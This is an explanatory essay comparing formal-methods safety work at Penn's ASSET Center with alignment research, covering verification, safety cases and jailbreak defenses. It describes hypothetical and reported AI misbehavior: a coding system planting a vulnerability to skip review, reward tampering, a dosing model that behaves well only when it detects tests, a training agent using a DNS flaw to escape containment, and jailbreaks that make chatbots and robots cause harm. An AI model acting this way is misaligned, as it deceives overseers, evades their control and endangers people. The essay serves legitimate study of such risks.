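# Penn's ASSET Center and the AI alignment community: two approaches to AI safety

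## What the ASSET Center and the alignment community each mean by safety

The ASSET Center (AI-Enabled Systems: Safe, Explainable and Trustworthy) is a research center at the University of Pennsylvania's engineering school. Its members mostly approach safety as engineers do, by stating what a system must do and then looking for evidence that it does it. The AI alignment community is a looser collection of researchers, many of them at the companies that build the most capable models, who ask whether such a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Both groups say they work on AI safety, but they mean somewhat different things by it, and a system can meet one group's idea of safety while failing the other's.

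### Penn's center

Penn Engineering founded ASSET in the summer of 2022, with the computer scientist Rajeev Alur as its first director. By November 2023 it had more than 40 faculty and 50 students (Melissa Pappas, *Penn Engineering's ASSET Center*, 2023). The faculty come from several departments and run their own research programs, and the center doesn't appear to have published a common position on alignment. Any account of ASSET's views therefore has to rely on what particular members have written or said.

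Alur told Pappas that the center draws on machine learning, statistics, natural language processing and formal methods. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for writing a specification (a precise statement of what a system must or must never do) and for proving that a model of the system meets it in every case the stated assumptions cover, which is called formal verification. Other members work in control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine such as a drone within a desired range of behavior. The ASSET Center's list of doctoral students with Amazon funding in 2025 included one working on provably safe algorithms for robots and autonomous vehicles, and another building a monitor to predict safety problems in self-driving cars.

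In its founding announcement, the ASSET Center chose medicine as its initial area of work and planned workshops with titles like "Patient-facing trustworthy AI: Is it a pipe-dream?" An early pilot project with Penn Medicine aimed to predict adverse events from electronic health records. Alur also leads a four-year, $7 million federal project on AI that helps clinicians predict how patients will respond to treatment, starting with breast cancer, heart attacks and sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Penn Researchers Seek to Develop More Accurate, Transparent AI Systems* (2024).

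On its home page, the ASSET Center says it aims to develop science and tools that let designers guarantee that a system does what they designed it to do, and let users trust it to do what they expect. "Guarantee" is a strong word taken from formal methods. The founding announcement described safety more loosely, including a system's ability to respond sensibly when information is missing and to recognize its own mistakes. Alur also said in the announcement that trustworthiness depends on who has to trust the system. A patient whose medication comes from an autonomous device may care most about safety, while a clinician may care more about the reasons behind a diagnosis.

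### What alignment researchers worry about

The alignment community has no formal membership, but its core consists of teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety and Palisade Research. People from all five organizations contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint research agenda whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev.

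Casper and colleagues concede that alignment has many definitions in the literature, some of them incompatible. A common one covers an AI's goals, values and behavior. But scientists still can't say what coherent goals, if any, today's models have, so in practice much research settles for "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." That is very close to ASSET's mission statement. The ASSET Center has also used the word itself. When it announced its 2026 student fellows, it described its mission as AI that is "reliable, transparent and aligned with human values," without defining "aligned."

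The two groups' slogans about safety barely differ, but the groups expect different failures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view at Google DeepMind. It sorts harms from AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise from many people and systems interacting, with no single one at fault. Misalignment means the system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer."

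Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a weak sense. They count a harm as misalignment if it comes from what they call an intrinsic reason, a factor inside the system or its training that the designers wouldn't endorse, even if the model can't put that factor into words. A lending model that marks down minority applicants therefore counts as misaligned. If a chatbot jokes about death to someone at a funeral without having been told about the funeral, that counts as a mistake rather than misalignment.

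Misalignment has two sources in this account. In specification gaming, the developers' training objective is flawed and the system exploits the flaw. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns an unintended goal that fits all of its training data and differs from the intended one only in new situations. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system whose developers reward it whenever its proposed changes to a program are deployed. The reward is meant to teach the system to write good code, but it fits the goal of getting changes deployed equally well. The system learns that goal instead and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. Once the developers trust it and relax their oversight, it plants a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review.

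Deceptive alignment is the risk that worries Shah and colleagues most. A deceptively aligned system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't want, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. It can behave perfectly well during evaluations.

The coding story is invented, but parts of it have experimental support. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models in settings that offered small chances to game the objective, such as flattering the user, and some of the models occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their own reward. The long-term goal in the story has less support. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that they had not yet seen goal misgeneralization produce a long-term goal.

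### The February 2025 workshop

ASSET's members have no equally detailed account of their own. The closest came out of a one-day, invitation-only workshop that Alur organized and the center hosted on February 26, 2025. According to the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the workshop was also a meeting for researchers with grants from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a US National Science Foundation (NSF) program in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Most of those researchers came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems (machines such as cars or insulin pumps in which software senses and controls a physical process). To include other perspectives, the organizers also invited people from machine learning theory and natural language processing.

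About eighty people took part in the workshop, thirteen of them from Penn. The rest came mainly from other universities, with six NSF officials and a few people from NASA, IBM and the company Galois. Nobody listed Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an affiliation. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), therefore records what a fairly broad academic group discussed, rather than the center's official position.

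The participants found no single definition of safety and sorted the ones they had into three senses. Safety with respect to system states concerns which states a system may enter. The most concrete version consists of rules like "a quadrotor does not hit the ceiling," which engineers can write in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. The most abstract version is avoiding harm or catastrophe. Safety with respect to adversaries means staying within acceptable behavior when someone tampers with the inputs or attacks the system, which is largely robustness. Safety with respect to people is a separate sense because a system can be safe in the first two senses and still seem unsafe to the people around it. For this sense, the participants asked that a system be able to communicate its expected behavior, its reasoning and its limits.

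They did agree that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance. Shah and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of misalignment, which they treat as a property of the model that one can assess, for given inputs, by examining the model alone. In their view, one has to look at the setting only for misuse, mistakes and structural risks.

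### A dosing system that never exceeds its limit

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to run painkiller infusions. The system reads the patient's weight, vital signs and pain reports, and chooses a dose *d(t)* at each moment *t*. The specification is that *d(t)* ≤ *D* at all times, where *D* is a limit set by the hospital's pharmacists. Between the AI and the pump, the engineers place a simple check that reduces any larger dose to *D*, and they prove that the check works. This kind of check is called a shield, and both groups approve of it. The workshop's participants list shields among the techniques for enforcing safety during operation, and Shah and colleagues recommend them as protection against mistakes. The proof doesn't have to involve the neural network, but it does need an environmental assumption, which is a condition about the world on which the guarantee depends. Here, the assumption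 is that the pump delivers the dose the shield tells it to.

Suppose the pharmacists chose the limit *D* for a typical adult, and a patient with failing kidneys is seriously harmed by a dose below it. The limit was wrong for this patient, even though the guarantee held throughout. In an old engineering distinction that Casper and colleagues use, the system passes verification ("did I build the system right?") but fails validation ("did I build the right system?").

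The engineers at the workshop don't simply take specifications as given. Under the abstract version of their state-based definition of safety, which is avoiding harm, the dosing system is unsafe. In *Science of Safe AI*, they warn that systems can fail when a model's assumptions don't hold in practice, and that each new patient may differ from everyone in the training data. The ASSET Center also listed a talk that day by Sandhya Saisubramanian of Oregon State University on "Aligning Agent and Human Norms via Specification Refinements." But the proof can't help here, because it starts from *D*.

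For alignment researchers, the answer depends on what caused the error. If nobody told the system about the kidneys, Shah and colleagues would call the harm a mistake and leave it to ordinary safety engineering. They might not discuss it at all, since they focus on harm large enough to damage humanity and exclude even a self-driving car crash. Casper and colleagues also exclude narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The device that best fits ASSET's early interests is therefore outside the scope of both alignment documents.

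In a variation of this example, the developers reward the AI for low pain reports, and it learns that heavily sedated patients don't report any pain. It keeps them sedated while always staying below *D*. This is specification gaming. A lower limit would contain the damage, but the system would still sedate people as far as the limit allowed.

The two sides are closest when an attacker alters the input. Someone changes a patient's recorded weight from 50 to 90 kilograms, and the AI picks a dose that is allowed by *D* but much too high for the patient. To the workshop's participants, this is clearly a failure of safety with respect to adversaries. Shah and colleagues would probably call it misuse, since the bad intent belongs to a person. The category matters little, because both would want a system that copes with hostile inputs. If the hospital calculates *D* from body weight, however, the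 attacker has changed the limit too, and the proof shows only that the dose is within the limit for a 90-kilogram patient.

The hardest case is a system that behaves well only when it detects a test. Suppose the AI is a general-purpose model that can tell the hospital's test records from real ones, perhaps because the test records are too tidy. It doses carefully in tests but goes back to sedating everyone on the ward. The shield still works, because it caps the dose whether or not the model detects a test, and the proof covers every input. But the shield guarantees only that doses stay within the limit *D*. The hospital was relying on its tests to check the model's behavior below that limit, and those tests no longer measure what happens on the ward.

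The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites experiments in which large models could already distinguish testing from deployment. Casper and colleagues describe an outside evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, in which the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded the results couldn't count as reliable evidence of alignment. A model that notices a test might still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, but the test can't show whether it did.

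### Right answers for wrong reasons

It isn't obvious how the workshop's participants would classify the test-detecting model. They do discuss an outwardly similar case, data poisoning, in which someone alters a model's training data so that a hidden trigger sets off bad behavior. One example in *Science of Safe AI* is a robot that misbehaves when it receives a special signal. Like the dosing system, the poisoned robot behaves well until the cue comes. But the participants treat hidden triggers only as an attacker's work. They have no separate category for a model that acquired unintended goals during ordinary training, which is the case that Shah and colleagues put at the center and label "The AI is an adversary." The participants' backgrounds may explain the gap, since someone who usually studies drone controllers seldom has to ask what goals a controller has.

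The workshop report still comes close when it discusses safety with respect to people, where the participants say that models which give a "correct" prediction for "wrong" reasons should count as unsafe. The dosing system gives the right dose because it has detected that it is being tested, so by this standard it is unsafe even before it has hurt anyone. This is stricter than the definition of misalignment in Shah and colleagues, which requires some harm, though their "intrinsic reasons" that designers wouldn't endorse are hard to tell apart from the workshop's wrong reasons.

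The proposed remedies also look similar. Shah and colleagues argue that overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and could always judge correctly whether to endorse that output. In its founding announcement, the ASSET Center promised techniques to reveal the hidden reasoning of AI systems, so that programmers could see how inputs lead to decisions.

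But a wrong reason doesn't have to be a goal. A diagnostic model might rely on the hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray instead of the lungs. A decent explanation method has a fair chance of exposing this, because the model does nothing to hide it. A deceptively aligned model would have reason to give a reassuring explanation along with a reassuring answer. Asking such a model for its reasons helps only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer.

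## What formal verification can guarantee, and why alignment researchers doubt it is enough

A mathematical proof about a system covers cases nobody thought to test, and it doesn't depend on the system's own explanation of its behavior. This makes formal verification attractive to anyone worried that a model might behave well only in tests. But every proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and most of the disagreement is about how good that description can be.

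### A braking car

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle. The specification is that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle. In the system model, the brakes engage 0.5 seconds after the computer's command and then slow the car at 8 m/s². The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m while braking, so it needs 35 m to stop after the command.

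The computer has only a sensor's reading of the distance, so the engineers add the environmental assumption that the reading is never wrong by more than 3 m. If the computer brakes as soon as the reading falls to 38 m, the true distance at that moment is at least 38 − 3 = 35 m, and the car stops in time. This proof covers every pattern of sensor error up to 3 m, which no number of test drives could do.

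Then fog makes the sensor overestimate the distance by 10 m. When the reading falls to 38 m, the obstacle is only 28 m away, and the car hits it at almost 11 m/s. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the sensor no longer holds. A wet road could instead make the system model wrong. If the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop.

The engineers could allow for 10 m of sensor error and brake at 45 m. The proof would then cover this fog, but the car would brake early in clear weather too. According to *Science of Safe AI*, participants in the Penn workshop worried that exaggerating the worst case could make systems overly cautious and therefore less safe.

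### A neural network at the wheel

Verification gets much harder when a neural network controls the machine. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool built at Penn for this case. The tool works with networks whose neurons apply the sigmoid, an S-shaped function σ, to their input. Because the sigmoid satisfies the differential equation dσ/dx = σ(1 − σ), the tool can rewrite each layer of the network as a set of differential equations, which is the same mathematical form as the physics of the machine. A second program, Flow\*, then computes a region containing every state that the combined system could reach. If the region contains no unsafe state, the system model is safe.

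Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tried Verisig on a small racing car that steers itself along a hallway. Alur was among them, three years before he became ASSET's first director. The car measures distances with laser rays (LiDAR), and a neural network turns them into a steering angle. The researchers modeled the car's motion and what each ray should measure from any position between the walls. They trained networks with two layers of 64 or 128 neurons by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The specification required the car never to come within 30 cm of a wall during a seven-second run around a corner, starting anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide.

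A full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays. With 21 rays, Verisig completed the proof for seven of twelve networks. It divided the starting strip into slices at most half a centimeter wide, and the average slice took more than an hour. With 41 rays it almost completed the proof for one network, and with 61 rays it completed none. Analyzing the network took about a tenth of the computing time. Most of the rest went to analyzing the model of the car and its surroundings, especially the LiDAR.

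The researchers then drove the real car in a hallway with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and about 90 percent of the runs were safe. When they left the surfaces uncovered, some rays bounced away and the sensor reported open space where there was a wall, an error in the same direction as the fog's. One verified controller went from nine safe runs in ten to none, while five of the other six still had nine in ten.

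In the covered hallway, the seven verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs and the five unverified ones in 45 of 50. These counts don't really support Ivanov and colleagues' description of verification as strongly correlated with safe behavior there. A controller isn't necessarily dangerous because its proof couldn't be completed, and ten runs per controller are too few to detect small differences in safety. The researchers could reproduce the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner, but they couldn't train a controller that coped with the missing rays.

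Tools have improved since then, and developers now compare them in an annual competition. Still, the examples the workshop's participants gave in 2025 were modest. One was local robustness, meaning that a network's output doesn't change when its input changes very slightly. Another concerned a family of small networks that keep drones from colliding with other aircraft. The participants called the problems of scale serious and said that strong bounds on the behavior of large language models are difficult to achieve in practice.

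### When a worst-case proof is out of reach

Engineers who can't prove that a system is always safe have several weaker options. One is a probabilistic guarantee. If the sensor's error exceeds 3 m in one braking maneuver out of 100,000, the argument about the braking car shows that the car fails to stop in at most one maneuver out of 100,000. Engineers can also estimate such a rate from experience. After 3,000 independent runs without a crash, they can be 95 percent confident that the crash rate is below about one in 1,000.

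*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) takes this approach to the same kind of racing car, adding random noise to each of its 21 rays. Guarantees like these suit an uncertain world better than worst-case proofs do, but they can miss rare events, as the workshop's participants pointed out. They also depend on an assumed distribution of inputs, so if the 3,000 runs took place in a desert, they would be poor evidence about performance on a foggy coast. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats the racing car's reflected rays as adversarial noise, because reflections don't behave like random errors around the true distance.

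Runtime monitoring would compare the range sensor with, say, a camera, and slow the car down when the two disagree. But the monitor has no ground truth during operation, so it would miss the error if the fog misled both instruments in the same way. Testing would catch the problem if it included fog. But the participants think that engineers lack good measures of how much of a network's behavior their tests have covered, and that the tests may not resemble real use.

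These methods work better together because engineers can use the proof to identify which assumption matters, then build a monitor for it. This is a good reason to state assumptions explicitly, as the participants urged, even when nobody can prove them.

### "Do no harm"

The car's specification was a condition on one number, the distance to the obstacle. If the system is instead a general language model and the specification is "do no harm," nobody has a formula for harm, and it usually happens after the text has left the system. A model might give the same accurate answer about the lethal dose of a painkiller to a worried parent and to someone planning a murder, and no check on the text alone can tell the two cases apart.

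An engineer could still prove something narrower, for example that a filter blocks every answer containing a phrase from a fixed list. This guarantee might be useful, but a model can do plenty of harm without using any of the phrases. More generally, the workshop's participants said that formal verification often can't handle semantic properties, which depend on meaning, because these typically have no analytical form.

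### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers think that formal methods can nevertheless address the dangers that concern the alignment community. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The braking car example had all three parts, with a few lines of arithmetic as the verifier.

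Despite the name, the definition allows several world models with different probabilities and accepts some guarantees weaker than a strict proof. But the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where possible.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that it is hard to rule out deceptive alignment by testing, because the system may recognize the test. Formal verification appeals to alignment researchers because a guarantee over all inputs would apply both in tests and in real use.

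Dalrymple was also the founding director of Safeguarded AI, a program at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In an interview from ARIA (2025), the program's director said that it had stopped selecting a team for its second technical area, and that the first would expand from a narrow focus on controlling cyber-physical systems to a mathematical toolkit that includes tools for verifying software and hardware. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the program has concentrated since May 2026 on this toolkit and its use in cybersecurity.

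### What such a guarantee would need

Critics doubt several premises behind Guaranteed Safe AI, including that a proof about a mathematical model can guarantee anything about the physical world. Engineers formally verified that the design of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain errors, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely. The best reply, and a fair one, is that people already trust bridges whose builders relied on models, margins and estimates, though those builders don't claim to have proved that the bridges will stand.

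A proof of safety also depends on somebody being able to model the danger. One ambitious proposal is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it can't make anything harmful to people. The proof seems to require a model of how any DNA sequence could affect a human body. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic called this sort of modeling "so wildly past the state of the art" that he had trouble describing it.

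Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and the use. A synthesis machine could refuse every sequence outside a list of known harmless ones, and nobody would have to simulate a body. But it would also refuse most new medicines. Like the car that brakes too early, it would give up usefulness for safety. That tradeoff is worse for a general-purpose AI system, which people want precisely for new tasks.

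Even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map one cubic millimeter of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. But proofs can use bounds instead of exact values. The engineers of the braking car knew only the sensor's maximum error. It's hard to say, though, what the corresponding maximum would be for a chatbot's effect on its readers.

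Finally, a proof about a machine applies only if the physical machine matches the one the proof describes. A customer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesizer can check the logic, but not whether the manufacturer changed a chip. Someone using a chatbot on a distant server has the same problem. Inspections and tamper-resistant hardware would help, as they do elsewhere in engineering, but they would require trusting inspectors and manufacturers, and part of the appeal of a proof is that it requires so little trust.

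### Whether proof is too strict for large networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, wants to use an understanding of a network's internals to verify that it won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. But ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that provable guarantees for large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. This objection would apply even if someone had the right specification and a perfect world model.

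ARC's evidence comes partly from work it supported, in which Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a very small network built like a language model. The most precise proof checks every possible input and is very long. The shortest shows only that the network is at least 0 percent accurate, which is true of any network. The researchers used their understanding of the network to write proofs of intermediate length, but the bounds became looser as the proofs got shorter. ARC's explanation is that a proof must account for every way in which parts of the network could interact, including interactions that don't matter to its behavior, and must assume the worst about each one.

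ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which assumes there is no hidden structure until someone points it out. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but that is the sensible estimate. Unlike a proof, the estimate can be revised.

ARC measures how good an explanation is by adding the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once one has it, both in bits. Its example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs TRUE. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, so without an explanation the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, adds 1 bit of explanation and lowers the total to 1 + 256 log₂(4/3) ≈ 107 bits. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other brings the explanation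 to 23 bits and leaves no remaining surprise, because a statement or its negation is always true.

Here the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect that in general. The method is still far from a working safety tool. The 1 bit for the OR gate, for instance, assumes that the only alternative was an AND gate, and it isn't clear what the alternatives would be in a real network. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes the current target as predictions about a network's outputs that are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling. Presuming a lack of structure is also somewhat risky when the worry is that a model is hiding something.

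The best reply to ARC is that engineers don't always need to prove anything about the network. The hospital's dosing system had a shield that capped every dose, whatever the network did. A language model that writes software could likewise attach a proof that its code meets a specification, and a simple program could check the proof. This works as long as a program can check the dangerous part of the output.

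### Cheaper proofs

Critics also doubted that AI would help with verification before it was too late. This objection has held up poorly for the proofs themselves, since AI systems now write long proofs that a computer can check. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* plans for "fleets of AI agents" that produce formally verified software and other artifacts much faster than people could. Because a proof can be checked without trusting the AI that wrote it, writing proofs is an unusually safe job to give to a model that might be misaligned.

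ARC's objection still partly holds. AI can find proofs that people would miss and write longer proofs than people can, but it cannot check every input to a large model. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different inputs of 1,000 fragments. If a large network has no compact structure that explains its good behavior, there may be no usable proof to find.

The objections about the world still apply almost in full. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI combined 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A proof about those equations stays true, but someone still has to check whether they describe the liquid in a particular pump accurately enough.

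AI can help with the modeling too. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that learn a model of their surroundings that people can analyze formally, and correct it as they go. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a model writes the rules of an environment as a program, and a verifier checks that the program reproduces the declared rules exactly. According to the paper, the remaining error "lives entirely in the specification and in perception." The patient's overdose and the car's failure in fog also came from errors in specification and perception.

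ARIA attributes its change of direction to rapid progress in AI. It has also moved toward problems where the gap between model and reality is smallest, since a program's code precisely describes most of what the program does. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. I think he is right about what the proofs cover, because verified software would give a misaligned AI fewer weaknesses to exploit but wouldn't change its goals.

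### Safety cases

Engineers who can't prove everything they need often write a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an organized argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument can include a proof alongside test results, operating records and expert judgment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models use safety cases to explain why they consider a system safe enough.

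OpenAI has since taken up the idea. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

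OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the protections such a case would draw on. The four layers, as 日本時事新聞 reports, are aligning the model, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm. An alignment researcher and a control engineer could both accept that arrangement, even if they disagreed about most other things.

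Containment also depends on the environmental assumption that no route leads from the training machines to the internet. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training exploited a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

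By contrast, the main claim of a safety case for the hospital's painkiller pump might be that the pump is safe for adults recovering from surgery on a monitored ward. The engineers would support this claim with the proof that the shield caps every dose at *D*, and with measurements showing that the pump delivers the commanded dose. The proof assumes that *D* is a suitable limit for these patients, and a clinical trial would supply evidence for that assumption.

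In medicine, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration also judges the evidence. The workshop's participants warned that the usual statistical methods often don't suit AI systems that learn from complex, constantly changing data, so even the case for a medical device's safety is weaker when the device contains one. But the hospital can at least identify its patients and count how many are harmed.

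OpenAI has no close equivalent of the clinical trial. Its evidence includes alignment tests, replays of records from its internal coding assistant, and attempts by its own strongest models to break out of containment. A pump engineer would recognize one of its safeguards, a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Anyone with access can time that response, but it's much harder to measure whether the monitors catch every incident that calls for such an order, since the ones they miss don't appear in the records.

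Outside scrutiny is starting to grow. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as independent assessors of the company's safeguards, monitoring and model alignment. Unlike a medical regulator, the assessors have no legal power to keep a product off the market.

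## Work on the same problems: jailbreaks and faithful reasoning

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Penn and at Anthropic have both built defenses against jailbreaks and studied whether the reasoning a model writes down actually produced its answer. Their methods overlap a good deal on jailbreaks but hardly at all on reasoning.

### Voting on altered prompts

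By 2023, an automated search could find strings of odd characters that, when added to a harmful request, made a language model answer it. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) introduced what they describe as the first defense against such attacks in *SmoothLLM*. All four authors worked at Penn, and Eric Wong is on the ASSET Center's faculty.

They had noticed that changing a tenth of the characters in these strings usually stops them from working. SmoothLLM therefore makes several copies of every prompt, changes some characters at random in each copy, and runs the model on all of them. A separate program classifies each response as harmful or not, and SmoothLLM returns a response from the majority group.

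If each of 11 copies defeats the attack with probability 0.7, the vote succeeds when at least six copies defeat it. The vote's probability of success is the sum of C(11, *t*) × 0.7ᵗ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵗ from *t* = 6 to 11, or about 0.92. Voting only helps when each copy is more likely than not to defeat the attack. If each copy's probability is 0.4, the vote succeeds only about a quarter of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the attack succeeds or fails independently on each copy. SmoothLLM changes each copy independently, but 0.7 has to be the particular attack's failure rate per copy, not an average over many attacks. If 70 percent of attacks fail on every copy and the other 30 percent work on every copy, the vote still stops only 70 percent.

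The 0.7 depends on the attack strings being fragile. Robey and colleagues assume that an attack fails once *k* characters of its string have changed. In one of their test sets, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. Changing a tenth of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the string, so if *k* is 5, the attack fails on nearly every copy. A jailbreak written in ordinary sentences doesn't fail this way, because a model can understand a sentence with a few typos.

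The best-known attack using odd strings worked 98 percent of the time on the open model Vicuna and 51 percent on Llama 2, and SmoothLLM cut both figures to below 1 percent. Against an attack that relies on the prompt's meaning, it only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. SmoothLLM also made the models somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5 percent of the characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent.

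*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps the vote but replaces the typos with changes that preserve the prompt's meaning, and reports a better tradeoff between robustness and ordinary performance. When SmoothLLM changed many characters, models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some automated judges wrongly counted that reply as a successful jailbreak. In 2024, Robey and his Penn colleague George Pappas helped create JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with a shared list of harmful behaviors and method for judging responses.

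### Checking a robot's plans

Jailbreaking a robot, unlike jailbreaking a chatbot, can directly cause physical harm. Robey, Pappas and others at Penn showed that jailbreaks could make robots, including commercial ones, collide with people or block emergency exits. The ASSET Center featured the work on its home page under the heading "It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots."

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) responded with RoboGuard in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. RoboGuard borrows much more from formal methods than SmoothLLM does. A designer writes safety rules in English, such as not harming anyone. As the robot moves, it builds a map of nearby places and objects. A second language model, which never receives the user's prompt, uses the map to translate the rules into temporal logic. If a person is standing in region 2, the rule might become "never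 go to region 2." RoboGuard then checks the robot's plan against these formulas and replaces any plan that violates them.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, whatever the user typed. But a language model wrote the formulas, and nobody has proved that they capture what the designer meant. The failures in the team's tests came from this step. In some trials, for example, the second model had to recognize that a hammer could be a weapon. The guarantee also depends on an accurate map.

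The researchers tested seven kinds of harmful behavior, with ten phrasings of each, in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per attack. The robot's planner ran on GPT-4o. Under the strongest attack prepared in advance, the robot carried out unsafe plans in 92.3 percent of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3 percent with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2 percent when the attacker could see its internal state and adapt. RoboGuard didn't block any of the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, the same kind of attack succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts before the researchers added RoboGuard and with none afterward.

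### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a constitution, a document that describes which kinds of content are harmful and which are acceptable. Anthropic writes it in ordinary language because a rule like "don't help anyone make a biological weapon" can't be written as a formula about regions on a map. Anthropic uses the constitution to generate training examples, and trains one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen the model's responses.

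*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the system that judges each response together with the question. The first check is a linear probe, which uses very little compute to take a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. It passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to block the exchange. Participants in the 2025 Penn workshop had suggested in *Science of Safe AI* that understanding a model's internals could help defend it, though they warned that attackers could use the same knowledge. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the newer system flagged 0.05 percent of requests, compared with 0.38 percent for the original.

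People Anthropic recruited to find jailbreaks made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, which would get detailed answers to all eight test questions. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests of the older design, 695,000 attempts turned up 13 serious vulnerabilities. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up three or four, so finding one is encouraging but not conclusive.

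An attacker who finds one method that works can keep using it, so these attempts also differ from a car's random test runs. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that one automated attack evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers on 92 to 100 percent of a set of harmful biology prompts. Cunningham and colleagues had conceded that no defense is perfectly robust.

RoboGuard comes with a proof, but only about formulas that may be wrong. Anthropic's specification is probably closer to what the company cares about, but it is too vague for anyone to prove that a classifier meets it. Anthropic has measurements instead, and they go out of date. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a classifier from July blocks, in more than 99 percent of cases, the jailbreak that prompted US export controls. That is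 a good result against a known attack, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

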